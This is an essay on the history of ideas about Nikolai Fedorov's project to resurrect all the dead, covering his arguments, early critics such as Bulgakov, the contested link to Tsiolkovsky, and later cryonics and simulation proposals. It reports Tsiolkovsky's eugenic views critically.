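# Nikolai Fedorov's Common Task: the project to resurrect everyone who has died

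## Fedorov's case for raising the dead, and his plan for doing it

Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian and Orthodox Christian, held that humanity's one proper task is to end death and use science to bring everyone who has ever died back to bodily life. He called this the Common Task (*obshchee delo*). He meant it literally, and his plan included searching other planets for the particles of dead ancestors.

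In March 1878 the novelist Fyodor Dostoevsky, who had read an account of Fedorov's idea, wrote to Fedorov's follower Nikolai Peterson to ask whether this thinker expected the dead to return in their bodies, and not just as an allegory. According to *Russian Thought Lecture 9 Nikolai Fedorov and the Utopia of the Resurrected* (Young, 2013), the answer was an emphatic yes.

### The librarian and his papers

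Short biographies of Fedorov differ on basic dates, including his birth year. Older works give 1828, but *N. F. Fedorov's Place in Russian Intellectual History* (Medzibrodszky, 2014) gives 1829, based on a baptism certificate found in the Tambov archives in 1985. Fedorov was the illegitimate son of a prince. He taught history and geography in provincial schools from 1854 to 1868, then worked in Moscow libraries, including twenty-four years at the Rumiantsev Museum, whose collection is now the Russian State Library. He gave much of his salary to the poor and lived largely on tea and cold food.

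After Fedorov's death, his disciple Vladimir Kozhevnikov found a scrap of paper listing three childhood memories: the pitch-black bread that peasants ate in a famine, the news that in war people shoot each other, and the discovery that one's own kin can be strangers. Kozhevnikov recognised in it a story Fedorov had told him. Hunger, war and estrangement between kin are the evils Fedorov later wanted the Common Task to cure. In 1903 he wrote that the idea had come to him fifty-two years earlier. The encyclopedia article *Fëdorov, Nikolai Fëdorovich (1829–1903)* fits this date, since it has him explaining the idea aloud from 1851 and writing it down at length only from the later 1870s.

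Fedorov published almost nothing, and never under his own name. Admirers attribute this to modesty. Medzibrodszky connects it with Fedorov's view that whatever a person writes consists mostly of what earlier generations left behind, so an author who claims copyright is taking credit for the work of the dead. Young adds that Fedorov saw writing as preparation for action, useless once the action had begun.

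After Fedorov's death, Peterson and Kozhevnikov assembled his notes, drafts and letters as *The Philosophy of the Common Task*. The first volume is dated 1906 but came out in April 1907, in Vernyi (now Almaty, in Kazakhstan), with "Not to be sold" on the cover. The second came out in Moscow in 1913, priced at two and a half roubles. Only the first volume was free, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov* describes the works as available only free of charge. Both editors died before they could publish a third. They had joined separate fragments, so the text is to some extent theirs as well as Fedorov's. They also chose the title, including the word "philosophy", which Fedorov disliked because he thought philosophers watched when they should act. English readers mostly read him in a selection, *What Was Man Created For?*, which Elisabeth Koutaissoff and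 Marilyn Minto translated in 1990.

### What the living owe

Fedorov argued that everyone owes a debt to their ancestors. Each person receives life, unearned, from parents who received it from theirs, and the parents age and die as their children take their place. The Russian word *dolg* means both "debt" and "duty", and Fedorov used it in both senses at once. He thought that having children only passes the debt on, and that the only way to repay it in kind is to give life back to the people it came from.

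A sceptic can accept the history and still ask why people should be bound by a gift they never requested. Fedorov's answer relies less on any theory of contract than on the grief a child feels at a parent's grave. He distinguished this grief from pride in one's ancestors, which he considered a vice, a roundabout form of self-love that fed patriotism and could be satisfied by a monument. Grief is about the dead person. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the point, one citizen or comrade can replace another, but nobody can replace a person we love, and remembering them is not the same as having them back. Once people grieve for their fathers and stop boasting of them, Fedorov wrote, they will see "the Earth as a graveyard and nature as a death-bearing force" (the 1990 translation).

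Fedorov thought it a mistake in reasoning to say that death is natural and mourners must accept it. He argued that our belief that everyone must die is a generalisation from the people who have died so far, and no number of past deaths can prove that the next one is unavoidable. People die of particular things, chiefly hunger and disease, and they are exposed to both because they depend on a nature that works blindly. He said that the eruption that devastated Martinique in 1902 killed people because scientists did not yet understand volcanoes. He concluded that death is "a property, a state conditioned by causes", and that a person who no longer had to die would still be human. His answer to critics who found this arrogant was that anyone who says death can never be overcome is claiming to know what death is, which nobody does.

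This is a respectable argument about future deaths, since removing the causes of death should remove death itself. But most of the Common Task concerns people who have already died, and learning to prevent a fatal fever doesn't teach a doctor how to revive someone who died of it. Fedorov also has to assume that people can put back together whatever nature has taken apart. Medzibrodszky remarks that Fedorov never even considered that nature might not yield to human reason.

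Why not stop at curing death for the living, then? Because of how he saw progress. In the ordinary nineteenth-century sense, progress meant that each generation stood higher than the last and had the right to judge it. Chepurin and Dubilet (2023), in *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons*, put this complaint at the centre of his thought. The living enjoy what the dead suffered to produce, call the result improvement, and forget who paid. Fedorov called progress "true hell" and said that the properly human task was to get its victims out. An immortality that began with some lucky final generation would make the injustice permanent. He denied that such a thing could even exist: "for the living immortality is impossible without the resurrection of the dead". (Longtermists, who give priority to people not yet born, start from nearly the opposite end.)

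Fedorov also made a political argument for the project. He hated war, and he did not think treaties or appeals to conscience would stop it, because the energy people put into fighting needs another outlet. What a moral society lacks, he wrote, is "a cause or task great enough to absorb all the energies" now spent on discord. Defeating death was the only task he thought big enough, and it concerns everyone without making any group of people the enemy. He saw that the problem was circular. People cannot master nature while they are divided, and they are divided because they have no common task. His answer was that the work itself would unite them, so they would not have to wait for brotherhood before starting. This is a hopeful guess about human psychology, since armies have fought over causes that both sides called sacred.

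### Raising the dead without waiting for God

Orthodox Christians already believe that the dead will rise, so Fedorov had to explain what was left for people to do. He could use a distinction between two Russian words that both translate as "resurrection." *Voskresenie*, the word for what Christians await, is something that happens to the dead. *Voskreshenie*, which comes from the transitive verb, is the act of raising them. Fedorov's whole project is *voskreshenie*, carried out by human beings.

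Fedorov found his model in the Gospels. Dobieszewski (2012), in *Nikolai Fyodorov*, explains that Fedorov saw Christ's own resurrection as a matter between Father and Son, as far beyond human imitation as the creation of the world from nothing. But Christ had also restored Lazarus to life in this world, and Fedorov thought Christ's followers should learn to repeat that act. They would have to work out the technique themselves, because Fedorov said Christ had shown what to do, "but not how". He did not think this would usurp God's role, because he believed God had meant human beings to govern nature from the beginning. In a passage Fedorov quotes in *Fedorov; Humans Were Created To Be The Heavenly Powers*, they are to replace the fallen angels as God's instruments for running the universe.

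The Last Judgement remained a difficulty, since the New Testament foretells it. Fedorov read the prophecy as a warning, like Jonah's announcement in the Bible that Nineveh would fall. The people of Nineveh mended their ways, and God spared the city. In the same way, Fedorov argued, God will raise the dead in wrath only if humanity fails to raise them in love. Nobody need go to hell if people do the work. Otherwise, sinners will be condemned to eternal torment and the righteous to watching it, which Fedorov considered a punishment too.

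Taras Zakydalsky, whose 1976 dissertation Medzibrodszky draws on, says that resurrection in Fedorov is physical, universal and immanent (achieved within this world by human effort), and that nobody earlier had combined even two of the three. The second claim must be wrong, since ordinary Christian doctrine already holds that all the dead will rise in their bodies. Fedorov added the idea that human effort would raise them.

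### From rain to the planets

Fedorov called the practical side of his project the regulation of nature, meaning conscious human control of natural forces, starting with the weather. His starting point was hunger. Chepurin and Dubilet place his main writings in the context of the worldwide droughts and famines of 1876–1880 and 1889–1891, which they argue colonial and capitalist relations made far deadlier. Fedorov did not believe that fairer sharing could solve the problem. He pointed out that nobody can divide a hundred pounds of bread among a hundred people so that each gets two pounds. He thought people had to grow more food, and that to do so they had to make it rain.

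Contemporary experiments that used artillery and explosives to try to bring on rain encouraged Fedorov. Gunfire does not produce rain, but the reports probably excited him because they showed weapons being used to help farmers. He wanted armies to make the same change, keeping their organisation and manpower but using them to fight drought. He thought people would eventually control the winds and rains of the whole planet as a single system of ventilation and irrigation.

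Scientists would have to change their way of life as well. Fedorov thought the gulf between the learned and the unlearned was worse than the gulf between rich and poor, because it separated thought from action. Scholars in towns might even find a change in the climate pleasant, while peasants went hungry when the crops failed. He wanted the learned to stop being a class and become "a provisional commission with a specific purpose", and to put the question "Why do the living die?" ahead of all others. Their laboratories would be in the countryside, and ordinary villagers would take part in the research. Every settlement would have a cemetery at its centre, with schools, museums and observatories around it.

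Fedorov developed the rest of the programme from the food problem, in steps that moved progressively further from agriculture. Solar power would replace coal, freeing miners from labour that he compared to a convict's. People would learn to control the Earth's motion and search for "new lands" beyond it. He treated the weather, the Earth's movement and the new lands as parts of a single question, how to be secure against hunger, and he equated this with the question of restoring the ancestors to life. He also wrote of using the Earth's mass and "transforming it into conscious force", which would then govern other celestial bodies, but he did not explain how this would work.

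If every generation came back and nobody died again, the Earth would run out of room and food, so Fedorov planned for the resurrected to live on other worlds. He answered the objection that those worlds could not support human life by saying that people would change to suit them, creating new organs for new environments. He suggested that the first humans ought to have learned to do this but had preferred pleasure.

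These passages are the main reason his name now comes up in histories of spaceflight, usually beside the rocket theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky. They also explain the label "Russian cosmism", which groups Russian thinkers who gave humanity an active part in transforming the universe. Fedorov is generally listed first among them, though he never used the label for himself. Medzibrodszky traces the canon to a 1993 anthology by Svetlana Semenova and Anastasia Gacheva, which brought theologians and scientists together under the theme of "active evolution". The German historian Michael Hagemeister has denied that any such movement existed. The label is useful for finding books, but it is weak evidence that these thinkers formed a school.

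### What he wrote about the method

Fedorov left a handful of statements about how the dead would be raised. He held that all matter is the dust of the forefathers, and that a sufficiently powerful microscope would find traces of them in its smallest particles. In his view, people must learn to understand and control every molecule and atom of the external world so that they can reassemble what has disintegrated and rebuild the bodies of the fathers as they were before they died. *Technological Resurrection Concepts From Fedorov to Quantum Archeology*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), quotes that passage and the next, in which he concedes that skill in arranging molecules will not be enough. The particles have dispersed through the solar system and perhaps to other worlds, and someone must first collect them. Elsewhere he wrote that each particle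 would return to the creature it first belonged to, and that light and heat would turn the ashes back into flesh and blood.

Fedorov described no procedure for rebuilding bodies from their atoms, and no experiment that might lead to one. Even with unlimited skill at manipulating atoms, his plan would face two serious problems. First, matter circulates, so over the centuries the same atom may pass through the soil, a crop and the bodies of several people, and it cannot be returned to all of them at once. Fedorov makes this problem worse by calling all matter ancestral dust. Second, to restore a body "as it was", the workers need to know how its atoms were arranged, as well as which atoms it contained. His remark about microscopic traces suggests that he thought a record of this survived somewhere in the dust, but he did not develop the idea. Twentieth-century writers took up this second problem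 when they recast resurrection as a matter of information and computers.

Fedorov argued that materialists had no grounds for calling the project impossible. He reminded them that decomposition is not supernatural and that the scattered particles cannot leave finite space. By their own account, the organism is a machine, and consciousness relates to it as bile does to the liver, a comparison that the German physiologist Karl Vogt had made notorious in the 1840s. Fedorov concluded, "reassemble the machine and consciousness will return to it", and added, "These are your own words".

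That addition shows that Fedorov, a believer, was borrowing his opponents' premise, not claiming that people are machines. If a person is only an arrangement of parts, and the parts still exist, then the obstacle to resurrection is practical, and a materialist who is indifferent to the dead is refusing to do the work. Christians have God's promise that the dead will live, so they have no excuse either.

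The argument works rather well as a tactic, but it does not explain what Fedorov thought would make the rebuilt man the same man who had died. A materialist could accept everything up to the last step and say that the machine would wake up as an exact copy rather than the same man. The theologian Sergei Bulgakov made this point in 1917.

### What he asked of the living

Work on the Common Task would be "the duty of all, without exception", Fedorov writes in *Nikolay Fyodorov on Resurrection* (online extracts from the 1990 translation, which use another spelling of his name). He therefore dismisses the socialists' "right to work". People who could work would have to restore the abilities of those who couldn't, not simply give them an allowance. Schooling would be compulsory and marriage would be managed collectively. Fedorov put the Russian tsar at the head of it all, as an autocrat standing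 in the place of everyone's dead fathers. He expected Russia to lead the world in this because its peasants still lived by kinship and the village commune, which the West had largely lost.

Scholars disagree about how alarming this is. The political theorist Sergei Prozorov sees Fedorov as partly a forerunner of Stalinism. Chepurin and Dubilet object that Stalinist power treated living people as material to improve, whereas Fedorov put the dead first, and they see in his vision a common life with no line between governors and governed. They can point to his remark that no society deserves to be called adult while it still needs surveillance, coercion and punishment. But that vision is hard to reconcile with having an autocrat. On the kindest reading, Fedorov expected compulsion to fade as people came to want what was required of them; he wrote that love works by "making duty towards others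 desirable". Even then, anyone who went on refusing would have no legitimate grounds to do so, because the duty is universal.

Fedorov also wanted people to redirect the energy they spent on having children towards re-creating their parents. He thought sexual desire drove the whole industrial economy, because factories made finery and comforts for people competing for mates, and that this competition led to war. He also thought birth was part of the same blind process as death. He did not ask for celibacy as an end in itself, but under his plan births would stop once the task was complete.

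Fedorov therefore writes of human beings chiefly as sons, and of the dead as fathers. Young remarks that he "wasn't a great fan of women", and Fedorov did describe urban culture as a cult of them. Dobieszewski defends him by pointing out that he matches the Holy Spirit with the daughter, insists on her equality with the son, and praises Antigone, who died for burying her brother, and Mary Magdalene, the first to recognise the risen Christ. This defence works for daughters but less well for wives and mothers, whose role in procreation Fedorov hoped to end.

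## The first critics and followers, to the 1930s

Fedorov's most famous readers admired him more than they agreed with him. Tolstoy felt lucky to live in the same century as him, and the philosopher Vladimir Solovyov called Fedorov his master and spiritual father. But according to *Navigating Spaceship Earth* (Young, 2013), both men and Dostoevsky used the moral and religious parts of his idea in their own work and left out the technology.

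In an 1881 letter, Tolstoy told a friend that Fedorov's plan was less mad than it sounded and that he could defend it if he had to, but that he had never shared it. Dostoevsky came closer to Fedorov's view. He wrote to Peterson in 1878 that he and Solovyov believed in a literal, personal resurrection on this earth. Many Orthodox Christians could have said the same without thinking that people would resurrect the dead themselves.

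Solovyov at first told Fedorov that he accepted the project without discussion. But in a later letter he wrote that raising people who are still devouring one another would be neither possible nor desirable. Fedorov expected the work itself to make people brothers, whereas Solovyov wanted them to become better before anyone brought them back. Nonreligious readers can share this worry, because the dead include many murderers.

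### Bulgakov's objections

The theologian Sergei Bulgakov (1871–1944) wrote the most thorough early criticism, in *Unfading Light* (1917). He was a sympathetic reader who had published an essay on Fedorov in 1908, and he never doubted that Fedorov was a devout Christian. He objected that Fedorov proposed to undo death without saying what life and death are.

Fedorov had used this ignorance against people who called death invincible, but because of it he also could not say that a rebuilt body would be a victory over death. Bulgakov saw two possibilities. Either a human being is a machine and death is its breakdown, or a spirit gives life to the body and death separates the two. He thought the project failed in both cases.

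If people have spirits, rebuilding a dead person's body restores only the body. Bulgakov held that a spirit cannot re-enter its corpse by its own power and that no human technique can call it back. He believed that only God can reunite the two, and that God will do so by giving the dead transfigured, immortal bodies. He compared the old body to a worn-out leather garment and saw no use in sewing the scraps back together.

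Someone who believes in souls could still dispute Bulgakov's argument. Parents make a child's body without knowing how it gets a soul, and many Christians believe that God supplies one. Fedorov thought God wanted human beings to raise the dead, so he could expect God to give a soul to a body that the sons had rebuilt. To rule that out, Bulgakov has to know which bodies God will give souls to, and he relies on scripture and church tradition for this. That may settle the matter for an Orthodox reader. For anyone else who believes in souls, his argument shows only that the workers can't complete the last step themselves, though that is still a serious problem for a plan that was supposed to need no miracle.

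Bulgakov next considers the argument Fedorov borrowed from the materialists, which assumes that people are only matter. He grants, for the sake of argument, that the sons could gather their fathers' atoms from across the planets, rebuild the bodies exactly and bring them to life, and that the rebuilt men would be conscious and believe they were the fathers. He still calls them "automatically moving dolls" and finds the thought of them horrifying. Resurrection, he says, requires numerical identity, which means that the man who wakes must be the very man who died, "not two identical copies of one and the same model". In Bulgakov's view only an immortal spirit can make the earlier man and the later man one, so a materialist is not entitled to speak of resurrection.

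"Dolls" is unfair, since Bulgakov has just allowed that the resurrected would be conscious. But his objection doesn't depend on Christianity, and it is especially awkward for Fedorov, whose whole case rests on a debt to particular, irreplaceable people. If the man who comes back is a stranger with the father's face and memories, neither he nor the son will ever find out, but the son has not repaid the debt.

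Materialists can reply that a watch taken apart and put back together is the same watch, even if it spent a week in pieces. Fedorov wanted to use the original particles, so perhaps the resurrected fathers are more like the reassembled watch than like the second coin.

Living bodies keep replacing their matter, so much of what made up a man at ten has left him by seventy. With enough skill, the sons could collect the boy's atoms and the old man's atoms and build both bodies. (The philosopher Peter van Inwagen used a case like this in 1978.) Each would consist of original parts in their original order. They can't both be the father, because there are two of them, and the sons couldn't use the atoms to choose between them. Putting the original atoms back in the right places therefore doesn't guarantee that the right person has come back.

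This helps Bulgakov against Fedorov but doesn't prove Bulgakov's own view. A reader could agree that reassembly yields a copy and conclude that the dead are gone. Another could reject both of Bulgakov's options and hold that a person is a pattern of mental organisation, so an exact copy might be the person after all. Later writers relied heavily on the second reply.

Bulgakov also argued that even a successful project would restore the wrong kind of life. Lazarus, whom Fedorov took as his model, returned to ordinary life, whereas Christianity promises the dead a transfigured life like that of the risen Christ. This objection matters only to people who expect transfiguration, since someone who expects nothing after death is unlikely to refuse more years of ordinary life. In any case, the people in Fedorov's plan would never die and could grow new organs, so their life would not be ordinary.

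Lazarus is a problem for Bulgakov too, since Lazarus's soul apparently did return to an untransfigured body. Bulgakov answered that Lazarus had not fully entered death, and he took Jesus's remark that his friend had "fallen asleep" as more than a figure of speech. This is hard to reconcile with John's Gospel, in which Jesus then tells the disciples plainly that Lazarus is dead.

Bulgakov's last two charges also depend on Christian premises. He said that Fedorov wanted humanity to "make do as far as possible without God", and that if the sons summoned real spirits into the rebuilt bodies, they would be practising something like necromancy. Fedorov would have replied that God had assigned the work. Christians who think a doctor does God's work by curing a fever have some reason to side with him on the first charge, though perhaps not on the second.

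### Whose atoms are they?

Long before Fedorov, Christians worried about how the resurrection would work when the same matter had belonged to two people, as when a starving man eats human flesh and it becomes part of him. Augustine answered in *The City of God*, in the early fifth century, that the flesh returns to the person who had it first and that God makes up the eater's loss from elsewhere.

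Fedorov also wanted each particle to go back to its first owner. But he could not leave it to God to make up the losses, because in his plan human beings have to do that themselves. The earliest generations would reclaim their particles, and later ones would not have enough. Even the sons doing the work would have bodies made partly of particles that had first belonged to an ancestor.

The obvious solution is to use substitute atoms. Living people replace lost atoms when they eat, and we still consider them the same people, so a few new atoms shouldn't make a resurrected father someone else either. But if substitutes will do, the sons have much less reason to search the planets for the originals.

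### Berdyaev and Florovsky

The philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev thought Fedorov the most original and "most Russian" of Russian thinkers, and wrote a long essay about him in 1915. He particularly praised Fedorov's reading of the Last Judgement as a threat that humanity can avert. Berdyaev liked the idea that the ending depends partly on people, whereas those who expect the end of the world usually think they can only wait for it. A Christian can accept this idea and still reject Fedorov's plan to raise the dead through technology, since in the Bible the people of Nineveh averted their destruction by repenting.

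Georges Florovsky, another Orthodox theologian, was much less friendly. In *Ways of Russian Theology* (1937) he objected, on grounds a secular reader could share, that Fedorov had little feeling for the individual personality and thought mainly in terms of the human race and its collective work. This is too harsh on Fedorov's starting point, because grief at a parent's grave is about one person, but it is fairer to the plan he built on that grief. When Fedorov describes the work itself, he writes about fathers, sons and generations, and very little about what any one of them might want to do with an endless life.

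### Did Fedorov inspire Tsiolkovsky?

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935) was a nearly deaf provincial schoolteacher who published the first mathematical case for reaching space with liquid-fuelled rockets in 1903. The Soviet state later honoured him as the father of its space programme. Popular histories often call him Fedorov's pupil, as Atlas Obscura does. If that were right, the Common Task would have contributed to putting the first person in orbit.

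Tsiolkovsky lived in Moscow as a teenager, from 1873 to 1876, and educated himself at the Chertkov Library, where Fedorov worked. In Young's account, Fedorov saw the boy's promise at once, brought him stacks of books, set him problems, taught him to take notes and gave him money when he could. Young adds that Tsiolkovsky later wrote with gratitude that Fedorov had taken the place of university professors for him.

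Siddiqi (2016), in *Tsiolkovskii and the Invention of Russian Cosmism*, casts doubt on the friendship between Tsiolkovsky and Fedorov. The usual source for it is an autobiography published in 1939, after Tsiolkovsky's death, in which he says that he "met" a library employee who turned out to be the well-known ascetic Fedorov. Siddiqi went back to the pencil original, from 1934–35, where Tsiolkovsky wrote only that he "noticed" him. Siddiqi found that the published versions had added details, which strongly implies that the two never spoke. He knows of no other mention of Fedorov in Tsiolkovsky's writings.

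Other testimony supports this. An early biographer who knew Tsiolkovsky well reported in 1940 that, according to the family, Tsiolkovsky had learned about Fedorov's life and philosophy from magazine articles as an adult. The journalist Konstantin Altaisky, who helped spread the story of Fedorov's influence, claimed in the 1960s that Tsiolkovsky had told him he had heard of the ideas about ten years after *The Philosophy of the Common Task* came out. Even that would be well after Tsiolkovsky's rocket paper of 1903. Tsiolkovsky himself named a different inspiration in 1911, when he wrote that Jules Verne had planted the first seeds of the idea.

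Michael Hagemeister gives another reason for scepticism in *Konstantin Tsiolkovskii and the Occult Roots of Soviet Space Travel*, where he argues that Tsiolkovsky can hardly have been Fedorov's disciple because their answers to death are incompatible. On its own, this is weaker evidence than the manuscript, since pupils often abandon their teachers' views. But it does refute the claim, which Hagemeister found in the work of the art theorist Boris Groys, that Tsiolkovsky designed rockets to carry the resurrected to other planets. Hagemeister (1989) also says in *Nikolaj Fedorov* that the Soviet writers who praised Fedorov as Tsiolkovsky's teacher in the 1960s and early 1970s produced work of little or no scholarly value.

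Siddiqi's version is better supported because he can show where the story changed. Fedorov may have been kind to the shy young Tsiolkovsky in a library, but there is no good evidence that he taught him or that they ever discussed space.

Indirect influence, through ideas then in circulation, is harder to rule out. Siddiqi thinks Tsiolkovsky probably did know of the Common Task later in life and finds echoes of it in his writing. In an earlier essay, *Imagining the Cosmos* (2008), Siddiqi had traced Russian enthusiasm for space to mystical cosmism as well as to faith in technology. By 2016 he was more sceptical that Fedorov had influenced the engineers. He found no sign that any of the active promoters of space travel in the 1920s took inspiration from Fedorov, nor any sign of such inspiration in the hundreds of memoirs about the Soviet space programme that appeared in the 1990s.

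### Why Tsiolkovsky had no need to raise anyone

Tsiolkovsky wrote far more philosophy than rocket science, and from 1914 he published some of it at his own expense. He believed that every atom in the universe is alive. An atom sleeps in a stone, without dreams or any sense of time, but it can feel in an animal and becomes conscious in a developed brain. In his view, a human being is a temporary "common home" for a great many atoms, which scatter at death and later join other beings.

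Tsiolkovsky concluded that death is "one of the illusions of a weak human mind". He believed that an atom notices nothing while it is in inorganic matter, however long that lasts, so its periods inside living things feel to it like one unbroken life. On this view, nobody has to search for the dead or rebuild them. Siddiqi thinks this belief largely explains why Tsiolkovsky showed so little sorrow when several of his children died young.

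Tsiolkovsky's theory does not offer people the return of someone they have lost. The atoms survive, but by his own account they carry no memory from one life to the next, and the person they once made up is gone. The poet Nikolai Zabolotsky, who read him avidly, objected that the immortality of matter would not satisfy anyone's longing for individual immortality. Fedorov would have objected too, because a son grieving for his father would not be comforted by the happiness of his father's atoms.

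A much uglier difference is that Tsiolkovsky wanted a perfected humanity to fill the universe and eliminate life he considered inferior, including all animals, most plants, and people he judged physically or morally defective. He reasoned that since my atoms may one day belong to any creature, I have a selfish interest in there being no miserable creatures for them to join. Hagemeister quotes him comparing this elimination to a gardener destroying weeds. In a 1918 text that Siddiqi quotes, he called for the extinction of what he termed the "lowest races". Fedorov's plan was coercive too, but it included everyone, and he wanted even sinners saved from hell.

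Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky agreed mainly on means. Both wanted human beings to control nature, run on solar energy, settle other worlds and give up sexual reproduction, so later writers could put them in one school. But Fedorov wanted to fill the heavens with everyone who had ever lived, while Tsiolkovsky wanted to fill them with a superior species that would eventually turn into radiation. Tsiolkovsky could also have drawn most of his philosophy from sources other than Fedorov. Hagemeister traces it to the German thinkers Ernst Haeckel and Gustav Fechner and to the Theosophists, an occult movement with an important centre in Kaluga, the town where Tsiolkovsky lived.

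### The followers in Soviet Russia

Fedorov had few followers. The first volume of his works had a print run of only 480 copies. A small movement formed around it before the Revolution, with a journal, *New Wine* (1912–13), and a collection, *The Universal Task* (1914). After 1917 the new government promised to remake society and nature together, which might have seemed an ideal opportunity for them.

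The Biocosmists, a group of anarchists and poets who organised around 1920, were the most vocal. They demanded immortality, the resurrection of the dead and freedom of movement in space. After Lenin died in January 1924, they announced that they would begin a programme to resurrect him. Their two short-lived journals, *Biokosmist* and *Immortality*, consisted mostly of poems about fighting death. These ideas resemble Fedorov's, but Siddiqi found that none of the people who pursued immortality in the 1920s, outside the small circle of declared followers, cited him as a direct influence. The Biocosmists also differed from Fedorov in claiming endless life as a right. He thought of resurrection as a duty to one's parents and would not have given priority to a head of state.

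The poet and musicologist Alexander Gorsky (1886–1943) was the central figure among Fedorov's declared followers in Moscow. They kept his Christianity but, according to Siddiqi, cared more about how science could make the plan work. Valerian Muravyov, a former diplomat, took this emphasis on science furthest. In *Mastery over Time* (1924) he argued that people who can control the elements of a thing can bring it back after it has gone, as a chemist can split water and then make it again. Bulgakov's objection applies to this analogy, because a son wants the same father back, while it doesn't matter whether the remade water is the same water.

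Nikolai Setnitsky (1888–1937), an economist, moved in the 1920s to Harbin, a Chinese city with a large Russian population, where he could publish work that could not be printed in Moscow. He and Gorsky wrote a tract there accusing Christians who accept death of treating it as a god. Setnitsky also tried to interest the novelist Maxim Gorky, who thought Fedorov remarkable but did not believe that immortality was possible. Gorky did repeat to Mikhail Kalinin, the nominal head of the Soviet state, Fedorov's saying that freedom without power over nature is like freeing the peasants without giving them land. *Izvestia* reported this in December 1928, in a short article for Fedorov's centenary. Such public notice was rare, and Gorsky, a member of Fedorov's circle of followers, had written this article himself under one of his pen names, A. Gornostaev.

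The police ended what remained of the movement. They arrested Gorsky and Muravyov in 1929. Muravyov died in exile, in 1930 according to Siddiqi and in 1932 according to Young's *The Russian Cosmists* (2012). Setnitsky returned to the Soviet Union in 1935 and was shot two years later. Gorsky was arrested again and died in custody in 1943. But repression doesn't fully explain why the movement stayed so small. Siddiqi points out that Soviet writers in the 1920s could still discuss mystical and occult ideas quite openly, yet hardly any of them took up Fedorov's.

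Russian émigrés in Paris and Prague kept some interest in Fedorov alive, and a second volume of *The Universal Task* appeared in 1934. A Moscow publisher brought out a large selection of his writings in 1982, with a stated print run of 50,000. After some copies had gone out, senior officials objected to the book as the work of a "religious-conservative utopian" and had every copy they could find withdrawn.

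## Resurrection as the recovery of information, 1960s to 2026

By 1982, when the Moscow selection of Fedorov's writings appeared, Americans had been freezing some of their dead for fifteen years. The practice, cryonics, goes back to Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher whose book *The Prospect of Immortality* came out in 1964. The book's argument, quoted by bheater in *Would you like to be alive in the year 5000 AD?*, joins "one established fact to one reasonable assumption". The fact is that extreme cold can preserve a dead body indefinitely. The assumption is that medicine will eventually be able to repair almost any damage to it, including damage from freezing.

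Fedorov wanted sons to collect their fathers' scattered particles, whereas Ettinger wanted to prevent the scattering and hoped above all to save the arrangement of the brain. In a passage that Hughes quotes in *The Future of Death*, Ettinger wrote that "we have degrees of identity", which we measure by whatever criteria suit the purpose. On this view, a patient who woke with half his memories would be partly the man who was frozen. Hughes adds that the law might treat someone who had lost too much as a new person, so people who sign up to be frozen may want to say beforehand whether anyone should revive them in that condition.

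In *Information-Theoretic Death*, Merkle counts people as dead only when the structures that held their memory and personality are so disrupted that nobody could recover them, even in principle. His example is someone who has a heart attack and is then cremated. Almost everyone Fedorov wanted to resurrect is dead by this test, because brains decay in the grave. Bringing these people back would require either finding a record of those structures somewhere else or working without one.

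### Simulating everyone at the end of the universe

In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler supposed that the universe would stop expanding and collapse. Intelligent life would draw unlimited energy from the collapse and perform infinitely many computations before the end, which he called the Omega Point. This would let life simulate every possible human being, including everyone who had died.

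Four years later astronomers found that the universe's expansion is speeding up, which *The Beginning and the End* (2013) counts against the theory. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, Tipler (2007) argued that the universe could still recollapse if something annihilated its baryons, the particles that include protons and neutrons. This would have to happen everywhere, including places our descendants could never reach. Tipler concluded that other intelligent species must exist to annihilate the baryons there, roughly one species for each region about ten billion light years across. This conclusion depends on his view that the laws of physics require an Omega Point.

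Recollapse has since become a serious possibility again, because recent galaxy surveys suggest that dark energy, whatever is driving the acceleration, may be weakening. Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025), in *The Lifespan of our Universe*, fitted the measurements with a model in which the universe ends in a big crunch when it is 33 billion years old, about 19 billion years from now. *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) treats a crunch as one of three possible fates. Tipler's proposal needs a crunch, but it also needs life to survive the collapse and extract unlimited computation from it.

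### What it would cost to run human history

A far smaller computer might be enough to simulate the people who actually lived. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) assumed that a computer would be conscious if it reproduced the workings of a brain in enough detail, perhaps down to single synapses. He estimated that simulating all human mental history would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, based on 100 billion people, fifty years each, thirty million seconds a year, and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second for each brain. Those inputs actually give about ten times that total. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10⁴² operations a second, so even the corrected total would take it less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

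Bostrom used these "ancestor simulations" to argue that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations like ours die out before they can run such simulations, almost none of the survivors choose to run many, or we are almost certainly living in one. He did not propose them as a way to resurrect anyone. His argument depends on the number of simulated people, who need only be *like* the simulators' ancestors. Turchin and Chernyakov, in *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead*, therefore go beyond him when they credit him with simulations that "effectively" resurrect people from the past. To resurrect a particular person, the simulators would have to run the history that contained that person, and Bostrom's argument provides no way to identify it.

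### Who took the idea from Fedorov

New Lines Magazine's *The Russian Ascetic Who Reached for Immortality* traces transhumanism, the view that technology should overcome human biological limits, to Fedorov. The evidence suggests that the Western authors discussed so far got their ideas elsewhere. Ettinger traced his to a science-fiction story he had read as a boy. Tipler took the Omega Point from the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, and Bostrom's notes cite computer scientists and philosophers but not Fedorov. They resemble Fedorov because they ask the same question, which people who dislike death can arrive at independently.

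Fedorov did influence some later writers. *The Future of Immortality* (2019), the anthropologist Anya Bernstein's study of Russian immortalists, describes transhumanists who claim him as a forerunner and declared Fedorovians, who mostly consider themselves Orthodox. The Italian writer Giulio Prisco acknowledges a strong influence from the Russian cosmists in Turing Church's *Nikolai Fedorov and technological resurrection, revisited* (2025). He says he read about Fedorov for decades before turning to a French translation of Fedorov's own writing, which he finds frustrating because the interesting passages are so diluted.

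Alexey Turchin, a Russian transhumanist, adopted Fedorov's goal and part of his argument for it. In *You Only Live Twice*, he cites Fedorov's obligation to the fathers and extends it. He argues that a woman resurrected alone would be lonely and would owe the same duty to her own parents, who would owe it to theirs, and so on until everyone is back.

### Turchin's resurrectional simulation

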